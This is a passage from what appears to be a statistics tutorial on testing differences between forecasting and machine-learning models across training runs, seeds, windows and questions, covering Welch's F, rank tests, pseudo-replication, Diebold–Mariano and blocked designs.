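The simplest response is to drop the failed run. In the running example this gives an F of 5.6, close to the original. But the analysis then evaluates D only when training succeeds, which favours unstable models. This is reasonable if the user can recognize a failure and retrain, but not if the model retrains itself every night unsupervised.

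Reporting only the best run favours unstable models even more. If two models have the same true mean but standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.10, the less stable model's best of ten runs will be 0.077 lower on average. Brigato and colleagues report both the mean and the best of three runs. The choice makes little difference to TimeMixer's standing on Exchange, because even its best runs averaged 1.40, while those of the other models averaged between 0.66 and 0.76.

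Capping replaces any score above a fixed limit with that limit. A natural cap is the loss of a trivial forecast, such as repeating the last value, because a user who noticed the failure could use that forecast instead. However, the choice of cap can change whether the result is significant. Capping the diverging run of D at 1.50 gives a significant F of 4.95, while capping it at 2.50 gives an F of 2.1, which is not significant.

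A third option is to report the failure rate separately from the mean of the successful runs. This keeps the most information, but estimating a failure rate precisely takes many runs. One failure in ten is compatible with a true rate from 0.3 to 45 per cent. With ten runs of each of two models, if one model never fails, the other must fail at least five times for the difference in failure rates to be significant under Fisher's exact test.

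All three options are defensible, so the researcher has to choose one before seeing the test scores. Someone who chooses afterwards can dismiss a favoured model's failures as accidents while counting those of its rivals. The rule should apply to every model and define failure without using the test period. For example, a run might count as failed if its loss on the validation data (the part used for choosing settings) is higher than the loss from repeating the last value. If the rule allows one retraining after a failure, the retraining is part of the procedure, and both attempts count as one run.

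### Language models with different scatter

Language models can differ in stability even when no run fails. Fezzi's cancer-trial study tested four models on 675 Phase 3 trials. The prompts described each trial's design but left out its title and registry number. The models had to give the chance of completion as a whole number from 0 to 100. To measure variation between runs, Fezzi repeated the same prompts five more times on a random 150 of the trials.

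The score was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen completed trial gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen stopped one. Higher is better, and guessing gives 0.5. Over six runs, Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 0.928 to 0.945, a width of 0.017. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both stayed between 0.835 and 0.885. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranged from 0.723 to 0.798, a width of 0.075.

If range width is roughly proportional to standard deviation, DeepSeek's variance was about 19 times Claude's, though six runs give only a rough estimate. The two models' ranges are far enough apart to distinguish them without a test. But pooling the variances could hide a small difference between Claude and a model with similarly low variance, because the pooled standard deviation would be two to three times Claude's own.

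DeepSeek's instability also produced a finding that a later collection reversed. In the earlier collection, DeepSeek ranked the trials with the most recently posted results slightly better when the prompt withheld the number of patients enrolled (0.710 without it, 0.686 with it). In the later collection, it ranked them much worse without that number (0.682 without it, 0.781 with it). The two collections differed in other ways, including how the software read the replies, but Fezzi thinks the earlier result was most likely noise.

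### How robust the F test is

Statisticians have studied these violations for decades, mostly by simulating groups with equal true means and counting false positives. They commonly call a test robust if its actual false positive rate stays between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent when the nominal rate is 5 per cent.

Skewness alone does little damage by this standard. In *Non-normal data*, Blanca, Alarcón and colleagues simulated three groups with many non-normal distributions, including cases where the groups differed in distribution shape and sample size. The F test was robust in every case, but this result covers only false positives. An extreme tail can still leave the test with almost no power, as the diverging run shows.

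Unequal variances are also fairly harmless if the groups are the same size and the variances don't differ too much. *Guidance for data analysis in split-plot designs when parametric assumptions are violated* (Blanca, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of two equal-sized groups, with variance ratios up to 5 and distributions up to strongly skewed. Across 840 conditions with 5,000 simulated experiments each, the false-positive rate for the difference between groups averaged 5.07 per cent and ranged from 3.58 to 7.32 per cent.

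The spread of results across runs can differ between forecasting models by much more than a factor of 5. If each model has $n$ runs and one model's variance is much larger than all the others, F becomes the square of that model's t statistic, with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The standard critical value is then too low, and for four models the false-positive rate approaches 12 per cent with ten runs each and 18 per cent with three.

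Unequal run counts make matters much worse. When all the true means are equal, the expected mean squares are

$$E[\text{MSB}] = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2(1-n_i/N)}{k-1}, \qquad E[\text{MSW}] = \frac{\sum_i (n_i-1)\sigma_i^2}{N-k}.$$

When the models are equally good and have equal numbers of runs, the between-model mean square (MSB) and the within-model mean square (MSW) are equal on average. With unequal numbers, MSW gives more weight to the variances of models with more runs, while MSB gives more weight to those of models with fewer. Suppose A has 25 runs and a standard deviation of 0.05, while B, C and D have five runs each and standard deviations of 0.10. MSB is then on average 1.8 times MSW even though the models are equally good, and George Box's 1954 approximation gives a false-positive rate of about 22 per cent. If the standard deviations are swapped, so that A has 0.10 and the others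 0.05, the rate is well below 1 per cent and the test has little power.

The first case is realistic, because the baselines that get only a few runs can also be the less stable models. In *Effect of variance ratio on ANOVA robustness*, Blanca, Alarcón and colleagues (2018) tested variance ratios from 1.5 to 9. They suggest treating any ratio above 1.5 as a potential threat when group sizes differ. At a ratio of 1.5, the standard deviations are only 22 per cent apart, a difference too small to rule out with a few runs.

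### Welch's F and the Games–Howell test

Welch's F test drops the equal-variance assumption by weighting each model's mean by its precision. With

$$w_i = \frac{n_i}{s_i^2}, \qquad W = \sum_i w_i, \qquad \tilde{y} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i\bar{y}_i, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_i\frac{(1-w_i/W)^2}{n_i-1},$$

the statistic is

$$F_W = \frac{\sum_i w_i(\bar{y}_i-\tilde{y})^2/(k-1)}{1+\frac{2(k-2)}{k^2-1}\Lambda},$$

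which approximately follows an F distribution with $k-1$ and $(k^2-1)/(3\Lambda)$ degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis.

In the running example, every weight is 10/0.0025 = 4,000 and $\Lambda$ is 0.25. This gives $F_W(3, 20) = 5.75$ and a p-value of about 0.005, compared with 0.0018 for the ordinary test. Welch's test loses little here, where the variances are equal. Delacre, Leys and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Parametric Assumptions Seriously*, argue for using it instead of the classical F test. Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) recommend Welch's t test as the default for two groups. The t test for A and D in the first section already used separate variances.

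For pairwise comparisons, Statistics By Jim, a teaching website, follows Welch's test with the Games–Howell test. It keeps Tukey's studentized range but gives each pair its own standard error and degrees of freedom. Models $i$ and $j$ differ significantly if

$$|\bar{y}_i-\bar{y}_j| \ge q(\alpha;\,k,\,\nu_{ij})\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s_i^2}{n_i}+\frac{s_j^2}{n_j}\right)}, \qquad \nu_{ij} = \frac{\left(s_i^2/n_i+s_j^2/n_j\right)^2}{\frac{(s_i^2/n_i)^2}{n_i-1}+\frac{(s_j^2/n_j)^2}{n_j-1}}.$$

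In the running example, each pair has 18 degrees of freedom, and the threshold is 0.063 instead of 0.060. A–D and B–D remain significant. The threshold rises more with three runs per model, from 0.131 to 0.166, because each pair has only 4 degrees of freedom. Welch's F can't include a deterministic model, because that model's weight would be infinite. Games–Howell can compare a deterministic model with each of the neural models.

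In *Neuroplasticity-informed hierarchical and uncertainty-aware modeling of secondary-school english learning*, Wang, Shaharom and colleagues (2026) compared their model for automated essay and speech scoring with six baselines. They trained each model with ten seeds and used Welch's t tests with Holm's correction. On one set of essays, their model had a mean absolute error of 1.10 (standard deviation 0.03), compared with 1.16 (0.04) for the best baseline. The difference is about 3.8 standard errors and remained significant after correction.

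Neither method fixes a comparison with a model that has a diverging run. That run raises both the model's mean and its standard error by about $M/n$, so the t statistic tends to 1. Using separate variances does keep the failed run from affecting comparisons between the other models.

### Logarithms

Taking the logarithm of each score before the analysis pulls in a long upper tail. It also makes the variances roughly equal if models with larger errors vary in proportion. The F test, HSD and Welch's test then work as before, but they compare ratios instead of differences. The mean of the logs is the log of the geometric mean $g_i$, so

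$$\overline{\ln y_i}-\overline{\ln y_j} = \ln\frac{g_i}{g_j}.$$

A log difference of 0.086, for example, means that one model's geometric mean loss is 9 per cent higher than the other's. The log scale suits comparisons where percentage differences in loss matter more than absolute differences. It also makes the arbitrary choice between MSE and RMSE irrelevant to F, because the log of a run's MSE is twice the log of its RMSE.

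Two models can have equal mean losses but different geometric means, though. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.00 in every run, and another has a loss of 0.50 in half its runs and 1.50 in the rest. Their mean losses are equal, but the second model's geometric mean is 0.87, so a test on logs would favour it, even though a user who cares about total error would have no reason to prefer it.

Nor do logarithms cure divergence. On the log scale, TimeMixer's best run at 336 steps is at 0.46 and its worst is above 12.

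### Rank tests on runs

Rank tests limit the influence of a bad run much more. The Mann–Whitney test compares two models by pairing every run $x_a$ of one with every run $y_b$ of the other and counting the pairs in which the first has the higher loss:

$$U = \sum_{a=1}^{n_1}\sum_{b=1}^{n_2}\left[\mathbf{1}(x_a>y_b)+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(x_a=y_b)\right].$$

With ten runs per model there are 100 pairs, so equally good models should give a $U$ near 50. The result is significant at the 0.05 level if $U$ is at most 23 or at least 77. If the scores in the running example are normal, D should have the higher loss in about 90 of its 100 pairs with A. A diverging run of D appears in only ten of those pairs, so it can change $U$ by at most 10, however large its loss.

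The Kruskal–Wallis test extends the idea to several models. It ranks all $N$ scores together and compares the average ranks $\bar{R}_i$:

$$H = \frac{12}{N(N+1)}\sum_i n_i\left(\bar{R}_i-\frac{N+1}{2}\right)^2.$$

If all the models have the same distribution of scores and there are no ties, $H$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. For four models the critical value is 7.81.

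Velarde, Brañez and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Source and Reproducible Implementation of LSTM and GRU Networks*, used Mann–Whitney tests to compare two recurrent neural networks with a baseline that repeats the last value. Each method has ten scores per dataset, and the test is calculated the same way whether these come from ten training runs or ten different series. They appear to come from different series, because the baseline has no randomness but its scores have a standard deviation of 0.053.

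In one-step forecasts of synthetic series with a weekly pattern, GRU had a lower error than the baseline in all 100 pairs ($U = 0$), and LSTM had a lower error than the baseline in 81 ($U = 19$). LSTM had a higher error than GRU in 91 pairs. All three differences are significant. For forecasts 20 steps ahead, LSTM had a higher error than GRU in only 10 pairs.

On bank share prices, none of the differences were significant, and the paper concludes that the networks perform just like the baseline. That is too strong for the 20-step forecasts, where LSTM had a higher error than the baseline in 76 of 100 pairs, one short of the threshold for being significantly worse. If the scores do come from different series, none of these tests show how much a network's error would change if it were retrained. The tests also don't use the fact that all three methods forecast the same series, as a paired test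 would.

In general, the Mann–Whitney test concerns the probability that a run of one model has a lower loss than a run of the other. Many textbooks describe rank tests as comparing medians, which is correct only if the distributions differ only by a shift. Suppose one model always has an RMSE of 1.00, and another has 0.99 in nine runs out of ten and 100 in the tenth. The second model has the lower RMSE in 90 per cent of the pairs, so a rank test favours it, but its mean RMSE is 10.9, so a comparison of means favours the first. The right choice depends on how serious a failed run is. The p-values of rank tests also assume identical distributions under the null hypothesis, so very different scatter can distort them.

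Rank tests also need more than a few runs. Three runs of each of two models can be ordered by model in only 20 ways, and in two of these, every run of one model beats every run of the other. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so the test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however large the gap between the models.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test builds its own reference distribution instead of assuming normal errors. The researcher computes a statistic such as F, shuffles the scores among the models, computes it again, and repeats this $B$ times. If $b$ of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original,

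$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

If all the models have the same distribution of scores, every shuffle is as likely as the original arrangement, so the false-positive rate is at most the chosen level however skewed the scores are.

A diverging run can produce strange results. The run is in every shuffle, so every F is close to 1, and small differences between those values determine the p-value. F is largest when the other runs in the diverging run's group have a high average error. In the running example, a diverging run of D gives a p-value of about 0.002, because D's nine other runs are also poor. If the diverging run belonged to A, whose other runs are good, the p-value would be about 0.99. The test remains valid, but the researcher still has to decide how to treat failed runs.

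Shuffling tests whether the distributions are identical, so unequal variances can cause a rejection even when the means are equal. Using Welch's statistic instead of the ordinary F in each shuffle largely removes this problem in large samples.

### Choosing the method in advance

Many researchers first test whether the variances are equal, often with Levene's test, and use the ordinary F test if the result is not significant. This check is least reliable with few runs, when it matters most. With ten runs for each of two models, the standard variance-ratio test is significant only if one sample variance is at least about four times the other. If one model's true standard deviation is twice the other's, the test misses the difference about half the time. With three runs each, one sample variance must be at least 39 times the other.

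Delacre and colleagues (2017) argue against choosing between the ordinary and Welch's t tests in this way. In *ANOVA and the Variance Homogeneity Assumption*, Kim and Cribbie (2017) instead try to improve the preliminary step by using equivalence testing, which requires evidence that the variances are similar before the researcher may treat them as equal. It is right to require this evidence, but a few runs per model will rarely provide it.

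Preliminary tests of normality have almost no power with three or five runs, and with hundreds they detect departures too small to affect a comparison of means. Any preliminary test also uses the same scores to choose the final method and to run it, so the 5 per cent error rate of each method on its own no longer applies to the whole procedure.

With ten runs per model, Welch's F and Games–Howell lose so little power compared with ANOVA and Tukey's HSD that they are a better default for comparing means. Researchers can plan to apply them to log scores if they care about ratios, or plan a rank test if they care about how often a model wins. If an unexpected failure makes the planned analysis look unsuitable, they can report both that analysis and a second one, along with every run's score.

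## What counts as an independent observation

Welch's test, rank tests and permutation tests each relax an assumption of ANOVA, but they all require independent scores. If one lucky training run or one easy month affects several scores in the table, the tests treat that single chance effect as several independent ones. What the researcher repeated to get the scores determines whether they are independent and which situations a significant result applies to.

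### What a significant result extends to

Forecasters can repeat at least five things, and each supports conclusions about a different population.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Where a significant difference applies |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Training data and test data | New trainings on the same data, scored on the same test period |
| Training samples | Test data | Models trained on other samples from the same source |
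| Test windows | The trained models and the series | Other periods in which the series behaves as it did in the test period |
| Series | The trained models or training procedure | Other series like the ones in the collection |
| Questions | The language model and its prompt | Other questions from the same source |

Only the seed varies in the running example, so the difference between A and D applies only to this dataset and test period. Running a hundred seeds per model would estimate that difference more precisely, but would not show whether it holds on next year's data, because a test year that happened to suit A would suit all hundred of its runs.

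Researchers rarely choose series and questions at random, so the populations in the last two rows are often poorly defined. A result on twelve financial assets applies to other assets only to the extent that the twelve are typical of them.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which repeated runs are no help at all. One model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, and neither ever changes its answers. Rerunning them gives the same scores every time, so the variance between runs is zero. Yet on a fresh set of 100 questions, either score would typically move by about 5. Wang calls the variation between questions data noise and the variation between repeated answers prediction noise. With $m$ questions and $r$ answers to each, the variance of the average score is

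$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{data}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prediction}}}{mr}.$$

More answers per question reduce only the second term.

### Pseudo-replication and its effect on F

Pseudo-replication means counting dependent measurements as independent observations. Suppose $m$ measurements have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$. Their sum has $m$ variance terms and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms, so the variance of their mean is

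$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

The mean is therefore as precise as the mean of

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent measurements. However large $m$ becomes, this number never exceeds $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand measurements carry less information than five independent ones.

Suppose the researcher in the running example trained each model only once. The models draw random samples when they forecast, so scoring the same trained model ten times gives ten different results, but all ten depend on the same training run. If variation between training runs accounts for a fifth of the variance of a score, $\rho$ is 0.2 and the ten scores give about as much information as 3.6 independent ones.

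When the four training procedures are equally good, the expected mean squares become

$$E[\text{MSB}] = \sigma^2\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right] = 2.8\,\sigma^2, \qquad E[\text{MSW}] = \sigma^2(1-\rho) = 0.8\,\sigma^2.$$

The correlation inflates MSB. It also makes MSW too small, because subtracting a model's own mean removes the luck its scores share. As a result, the F ratio is typically 3.5 times as large as it should be, and about half of such experiments would produce an F above the critical value of 2.87. Dividing the observed F of 6.13 by 3.5 gives 1.75, with a p-value of about 0.17. Scoring each trained model 100 times instead of ten would increase false positives to about 96 per cent of experiments.

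The researcher couldn't detect this from the table, because one training per model doesn't show how much trainings differ. The remedy is to train each model several times, average the repeated scores within each training, and analyse those averages. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) makes the same point about methods for removing the influence of selected data from a trained model. If results vary at all with the training seed, repeating only the later stage can't give a reliable estimate of average performance.

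The correlation can be much higher than 0.2. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measures both kinds of variation in generative models. For precision, a quality score, the spread between trainings was 1.14 times the spread between repeated samples from one training. That implies a correlation of about 0.57, so ten evaluations of one trained model give about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. For recall, another score, the spread between trainings was smaller than the spread between repeated samples.

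Luck that affects every model equally does less harm. A difficult test period raises the errors of A, B, C and D, and the shared increase cancels when the researcher compares them. If the period suits one model better than another, that difference remains in the comparison.

### Daily errors and the Diebold–Mariano test

A researcher who trains two models once each may still have hundreds of daily forecast errors from both. An ordinary t test on the daily differences assumes the differences are independent, but they rarely are. A model that misses a change in demand on Monday will probably still be wrong on Tuesday.

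The Diebold–Mariano test, from 1995, allows for this. Let $d_t$ be the loss of the first model on day $t$ minus the loss of the second. The null hypothesis is that $d_t$ averages zero in the long run. With $m$ forecasts made $h$ steps ahead, *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation, gives the statistic as

$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/m}},$$

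where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the daily differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ days apart. The sum in the inner brackets estimates the long-run variance. Under the null hypothesis the statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples, provided that the dependence fades quickly enough.

Suppose the mean difference over 365 days is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Treating the days as independent gives a statistic of 2.39 and a p-value of 0.017. But if the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.5 and halves with each further day, the long-run variance is $1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = 3$ times the ordinary variance. The 365 days then estimate the mean only as precisely as about 122 independent days would. Using the long-run variance, the statistic falls to 1.38 and the p-value rises to 0.17.

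The formula stops at lag $h-1$ because forecasts made several steps ahead overlap, while the errors of ideal one-step forecasts are uncorrelated. The errors of real models can be correlated at longer lags. Motamedi, Dawson and colleagues (2021), in *Demand Forecasting for Platelet Usage*, forecast hospitals' daily use of platelets. The errors of their ARIMA model, a classical time series method, were correlated at seven days and multiples of seven because the model did not include the weekly cycle. With $h=1$ the sum in the formula is empty, so the statistic would not account for any such correlation in the loss differences. A long-run variance estimator that includes more lags, usually with declining weights, is safer. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) notes that positive autocorrelation is typical in macroeconomic studies.

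Short test periods need a further correction. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed multiplying the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+1-2h+h(h-1)/m}{m}}$$

and comparing it with a t distribution on $m-1$ degrees of freedom. For 60 monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead, the factor is 0.81.

Neither adjustment makes the test reliable when the dependence is very strong. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that the test loses power as autocorrelation rises. Past a certain threshold, it has no power and also rejects true null hypotheses too often. *Statistical tests for multiple forecast comparison* finds that the version for three or more models gives too many false positives in moderate samples, and that a correction removes only part of the excess.

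The test also compares particular forecasts, not training procedures. If it shows that one trained network beats another, the result applies to those two sets of weights over similar future periods, and retraining both networks could reverse it.

### An ANOVA on signed errors

Motamedi and colleagues also used daily errors in an ANOVA to compare three models of platelet demand in Hamilton, Ontario: lasso regression, a random forest and an LSTM network. Their repeated-measures ANOVA, which compares the models day by day, gave F = 35.86 and a p-value below 0.001.

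The scores in this ANOVA were signed residuals (actual demand minus forecast demand), which averaged 0.16 units for lasso, −0.44 for the random forest and 1.27 for the LSTM. The test therefore compared bias. It shows that the LSTM's forecasts were too low on average relative to the other two models' forecasts, but not that they were less accurate. A model that is 10 units too high on half the days and 10 too low on the rest has a mean residual of zero, so on this measure it would look better than a model that is always 1 unit too low.

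With daily retraining on two years of data, the study's mean absolute errors were 4.88 for lasso, 4.59 for the random forest and 4.54 for the LSTM. Ranking the models by bias reverses this order, with lasso the least biased and the LSTM the most. The ranking changes again under RMSE, which is about 6.4 for lasso, 8.8 for the random forest and 8.4 for the LSTM when calculated from the means and standard deviations of the residuals.

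Bias is worth testing separately, because persistent under-forecasting leaves hospitals short of platelets. But a test of accuracy needs absolute or squared errors as its scores. Both tests must allow for correlation between days, which an ordinary repeated-measures ANOVA does not.

### Folds that share training data

In ten-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into ten parts and trains the model ten times, each time holding out a different part as the test set. This yields ten scores, but any two training sets share eight-ninths of their data, so an unusual set of observations can affect nearly all the scores.

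Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction to the paired t test. With $J$ differences between two models, a mean difference of $\bar{d}$ and a standard deviation of $s_d$, the corrected statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{J}+\dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}.$$

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through an example with 50 differences, a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040, where each test set is one-ninth the size of its training set. The ordinary paired test gives $t = 4.42$ ($p = 0.000055$), while the corrected test gives $t = 1.73$ ($p = 0.091$). More repetitions would barely increase the corrected $t$, because the second term under the root does not shrink as $J$ grows.

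That term is in effect a guess about the correlation. By the same arithmetic as before, the sample variance of the differences estimates $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, while the variance of their mean is $\sigma^2[1+(J-1)\rho]/J$. The correction is exact when $\rho$ equals the test set's share of the data, which is 0.1 in this example. It overstates the variance if the true correlation is lower and understates it if the correlation is higher. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) describes a setting where the correction overstates the variance, and adds that no variance correction can fix a statistic whose limiting distribution isn't normal.

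Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of the variance of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every data distribution, a result cited in *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026). The correlation is hard to estimate from the folds themselves because, as the two expressions above show, the spread between folds provides one equation for two unknowns, $\sigma^2$ and $\rho$. A shift that affects every fold equally does not change that spread.

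Repeating cross-validation with new random splits does not solve this problem. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) separates the variance into split noise, which comes from the random assignment of observations to folds, and sampling variance, which comes from having this dataset rather than another. Repetition reduces only split noise.

Runs with different seeds can have the same problem. In some experiments the seed determines the split into training and test data as well as the initial weights, so runs with different seeds share observations. *Beyond Differences* (2026) estimates the resulting correlation from how much the test sets and training sets overlap. In most of its real datasets, a test observation under one seed has a 20 per cent chance of being in the test set under another. If the scores had a correlation of 0.2, 30 seeds would provide only as much information as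 4.4 independent runs.

Forecasters usually move the forecast date forward and retrain on all earlier data, because random splits would let a model train on data from after the forecast date. Nadeau and Bengio's correction does not fit this design well, because the overlap between training sets depends on how far apart the forecast dates are and the errors may be autocorrelated.

### Four metrics from one set of predictions

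Sevinc, Ucan and Kaya (2025), in *A Distillation Approach to Transformer-Based Medical Image Classification with Limited Data*, tested six image classifiers on 394 brain scans. They reported one value per model for each of four metrics (accuracy, precision, recall and F1), then ran a one-way ANOVA on the 24 values, followed by Tukey's HSD. The ANOVA gave an F statistic of 35.3, and they concluded that the models differed significantly.

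The test used the four evaluation metrics as groups and the six models as replicates. Its degrees of freedom are 3 and 20, which fits four groups of six values, whereas six models with four values each would give 5 and 18. The ANOVA table also labels the groups as evaluation metrics. The "B2 model", which Tukey's test found superior to the others, is precision, so the result shows that precision was higher on average than accuracy, recall and F1.

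Regrouping the published values by model gives an F of about 0.5, far from significant. This regrouping treats four metrics from the same predictions as if they were four runs, a flaw the original analysis avoided by accident. The differences between metrics also inflate MSW. Removing those differences by treating each metric as a block raises F to about 11, with a p-value below 0.001. That low p-value is the result of pseudo-replication, because a model that happens to classify a few more scans correctly tends to improve on all four metrics at once.

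The study does have 394 test images. DeiT, the best model, classified 329 correctly, and ViTx16, the worst, classified 313. If the images were independent and each model had been tested on its own set, the gap would be about 1.5 standard errors. A paired test might be more sensitive because both models were tested on the same images, but it needs the results for each image. Its conclusions would still generalize only to new images, not to new training runs.

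### Windows and seeds kept apart

Some recent forecasting work reports the different sources of variation separately. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HopFormer*, compare their forecasting model with ten neural baselines, using three seeds per model and many forecast dates. Write $\ell_{s,w}$ for the loss with seed $s$ on forecast date $w$. They publish two standard deviations for each model:

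$$SD_{\text{window}} = \text{sd}_w\big(\text{mean}_s\,\ell_{s,w}\big), \qquad SD_{\text{seed}} = \text{sd}_s\big(\text{mean}_w\,\ell_{s,w}\big).$$

The variation in a model's scores across forecast dates measures how much the difficulty of forecasting changes, and the variation in its overall score across training runs measures how much retraining changes that score.

One dataset contains five series of hourly electricity prices, with 366 daily forecasts in the test period. The loss is the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the MAE by the average difference between prices 24 hours apart in the training data. HopFormer's loss had a standard deviation of 0.411 across windows and 0.001 across seeds. On a synthetic electricity dataset, TiDE's loss varied more across seeds (3.261) than across windows (1.272), so neither standard deviation can be used as an estimate of the other.

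The price data also show how much the choice of observation affects a test. HopFormer's mean loss was 0.524, compared with 0.612 for a baseline called TimeXer. If the three seeds are the observations, the gap is about 15 standard errors, so HopFormer would almost certainly stay ahead on these 366 days if both models were retrained.

To test whether their results would hold on other days, Zhang and colleagues average over the seeds and resample blocks of consecutive forecast dates, which preserves the dependence between neighbouring days. With seven-day blocks, the p-value against TimeXer was 0.025 after Holm's correction for 252 planned comparisons. With longer blocks, it rose as high as 0.068. Against TSMixerX, another baseline, it rose from 0.0495 to 0.48. The researchers call a result stable only if it is significant at all three block lengths they chose, so neither of these results is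 stable. The rule is strict but sensible when nobody knows how long the dependence lasts.

### Many questions, one set of forecasts

The opposite design has many questions and only one final forecast for each. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a language-model system that combines several forecasts into a single probability. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the system's Brier score was 0.1258, against 0.1106 for the market price. To test the gap, they calculated the difference in score on each question, shifted the differences to average zero, and resampled the questions 10,000 times, which gave a p-value of 0.057.

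They caution that this procedure does not account for randomness in the model's outputs, which they study separately by drawing 50 forecasts per question. Individual forecasts varied enough that the average score changed noticeably even over 1,610 questions. Averaging several forecasts improved the score.

The caution is partly unnecessary because each score already reflects the randomness in one set of outputs, so the spread between questions includes both data noise and prediction noise. If that randomness is independent across questions, resampling questions accounts for both. A single pass cannot show how much the score would change if someone reran the system on the same questions. It also misses anything that shifts all the forecasts together, such as a change in the search tool.

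Dependence between questions may be a bigger problem. The code for building the question set lists five forecast dates for each market, ranging from one day to 90 days or more before closing. If all five are in the benchmark, the 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, and the five versions of each share one outcome. If the score differences within a market had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,610 questions would provide about as much information as 540 independent ones, and a two-sided p-value of 0.057 would become about 0.27. Resampling whole markets would account for this dependence without requiring an estimate of the correlation.

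### Which source of variation is largest

In an early systematic comparison, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, and held the others fixed. They did this on five tasks involving images, text and protein fragments. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. The search for good settings caused about as much variance as the initial weights. On the three classification tasks they checked, the limited size of the test set could explain most of the variation from resampling.

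None of those tasks was forecasting, and some later results differ. Wang compared many pairs of language models and found that prediction noise (from repeated answers) usually exceeded data noise (from the choice of questions). On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. The results differ partly because Bouthillier and colleagues measured the variation in one model's score, whereas Wang measured variation in the difference between two models on the same questions, so the effect of question difficulty common to both models cancels out.

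The number of seeds needed also depends on the score. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained game-playing agents with 30 seeds per design and scored each agent repeatedly on the same maps. About ten seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success rate. Using a yes/no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would have required about a hundred, because 76 per cent of the verdict's variance between seeds came from randomness in the evaluation.

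Reveron-Fonseca treats the seed as the unit of analysis and states that "maps are not replicates". The study also gives a formula for planning, which carries over to forecasting if test windows take the place of maps. With $n_s$ seeds, $n_w$ independent windows and $n_r$ repeated evaluations, the variance of a mean score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{window}}}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{window}}}{n_s n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_w n_r}.$$

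The second term belongs in the formula only if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about new windows. The same formula works for the difference between two models if each variance is computed from the differences.

Suppose the difference between two forecasters has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds and 0.20 between windows, and that the last two terms are negligible. Ten seeds and 20 windows give a standard error of 0.047. Increasing the seeds to 100 lowers it only to 0.045, while increasing the windows to 80 instead lowers it to 0.027. But seeds are usually easier to add, because more windows may require a longer history than the researcher has, or several more years of waiting.

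## Comparisons on the same seeds, series or questions

Dependence between scores can also help a comparison, because subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the difficulty they share. Statisticians call a design that relies on this a blocked design. A block is anything the researcher scores every model on, such as a data split, a series or a question.

In the running example so far, A's ten runs had nothing to do with B's. Suppose instead that the researcher makes ten splits of the data into training and test parts, and trains each model once on every split. The means and standard deviations stay the same, but a split that is hard for one model now tends to be hard for the others, and the scores of any two models have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.8 across the splits. The variance of the difference between A and D on one split is

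$$\text{Var}(y_{Dj}-y_{Aj}) = \sigma^2+\sigma^2-2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

The variance of the difference between two models on the same split is 0.001, compared with 0.005 for unrelated runs. If the differences are independent from split to split, the standard error of the gap falls from 0.0224 to 0.01, and the t statistic for A and D rises from 4.0 to 9.0. It would take 50 unrelated runs of each model to get the same precision.

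### Splitting the sum of squares three ways

The blocked ANOVA extends this subtraction to any number of models. It adds a term $\beta_j$ for how much harder or easier block $j$ is than average:

$$y_{ij} = \mu+\tau_i+\beta_j+e_{ij}.$$

Suppose the four models average 1.04 overall and 1.10 on one split, a difference of 0.06. Model A averages 1.00 overall and scores 1.07 on that split. The ANOVA that accounts for splits adds the 0.06 to A's mean and predicts 1.06, which leaves an error of 0.01. The one-way ANOVA would have counted the full 0.07 between A's score and its mean as error.

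With $b$ blocks and one score per model in each, the old within-model sum of squares splits into a part for blocks and a smaller error part:

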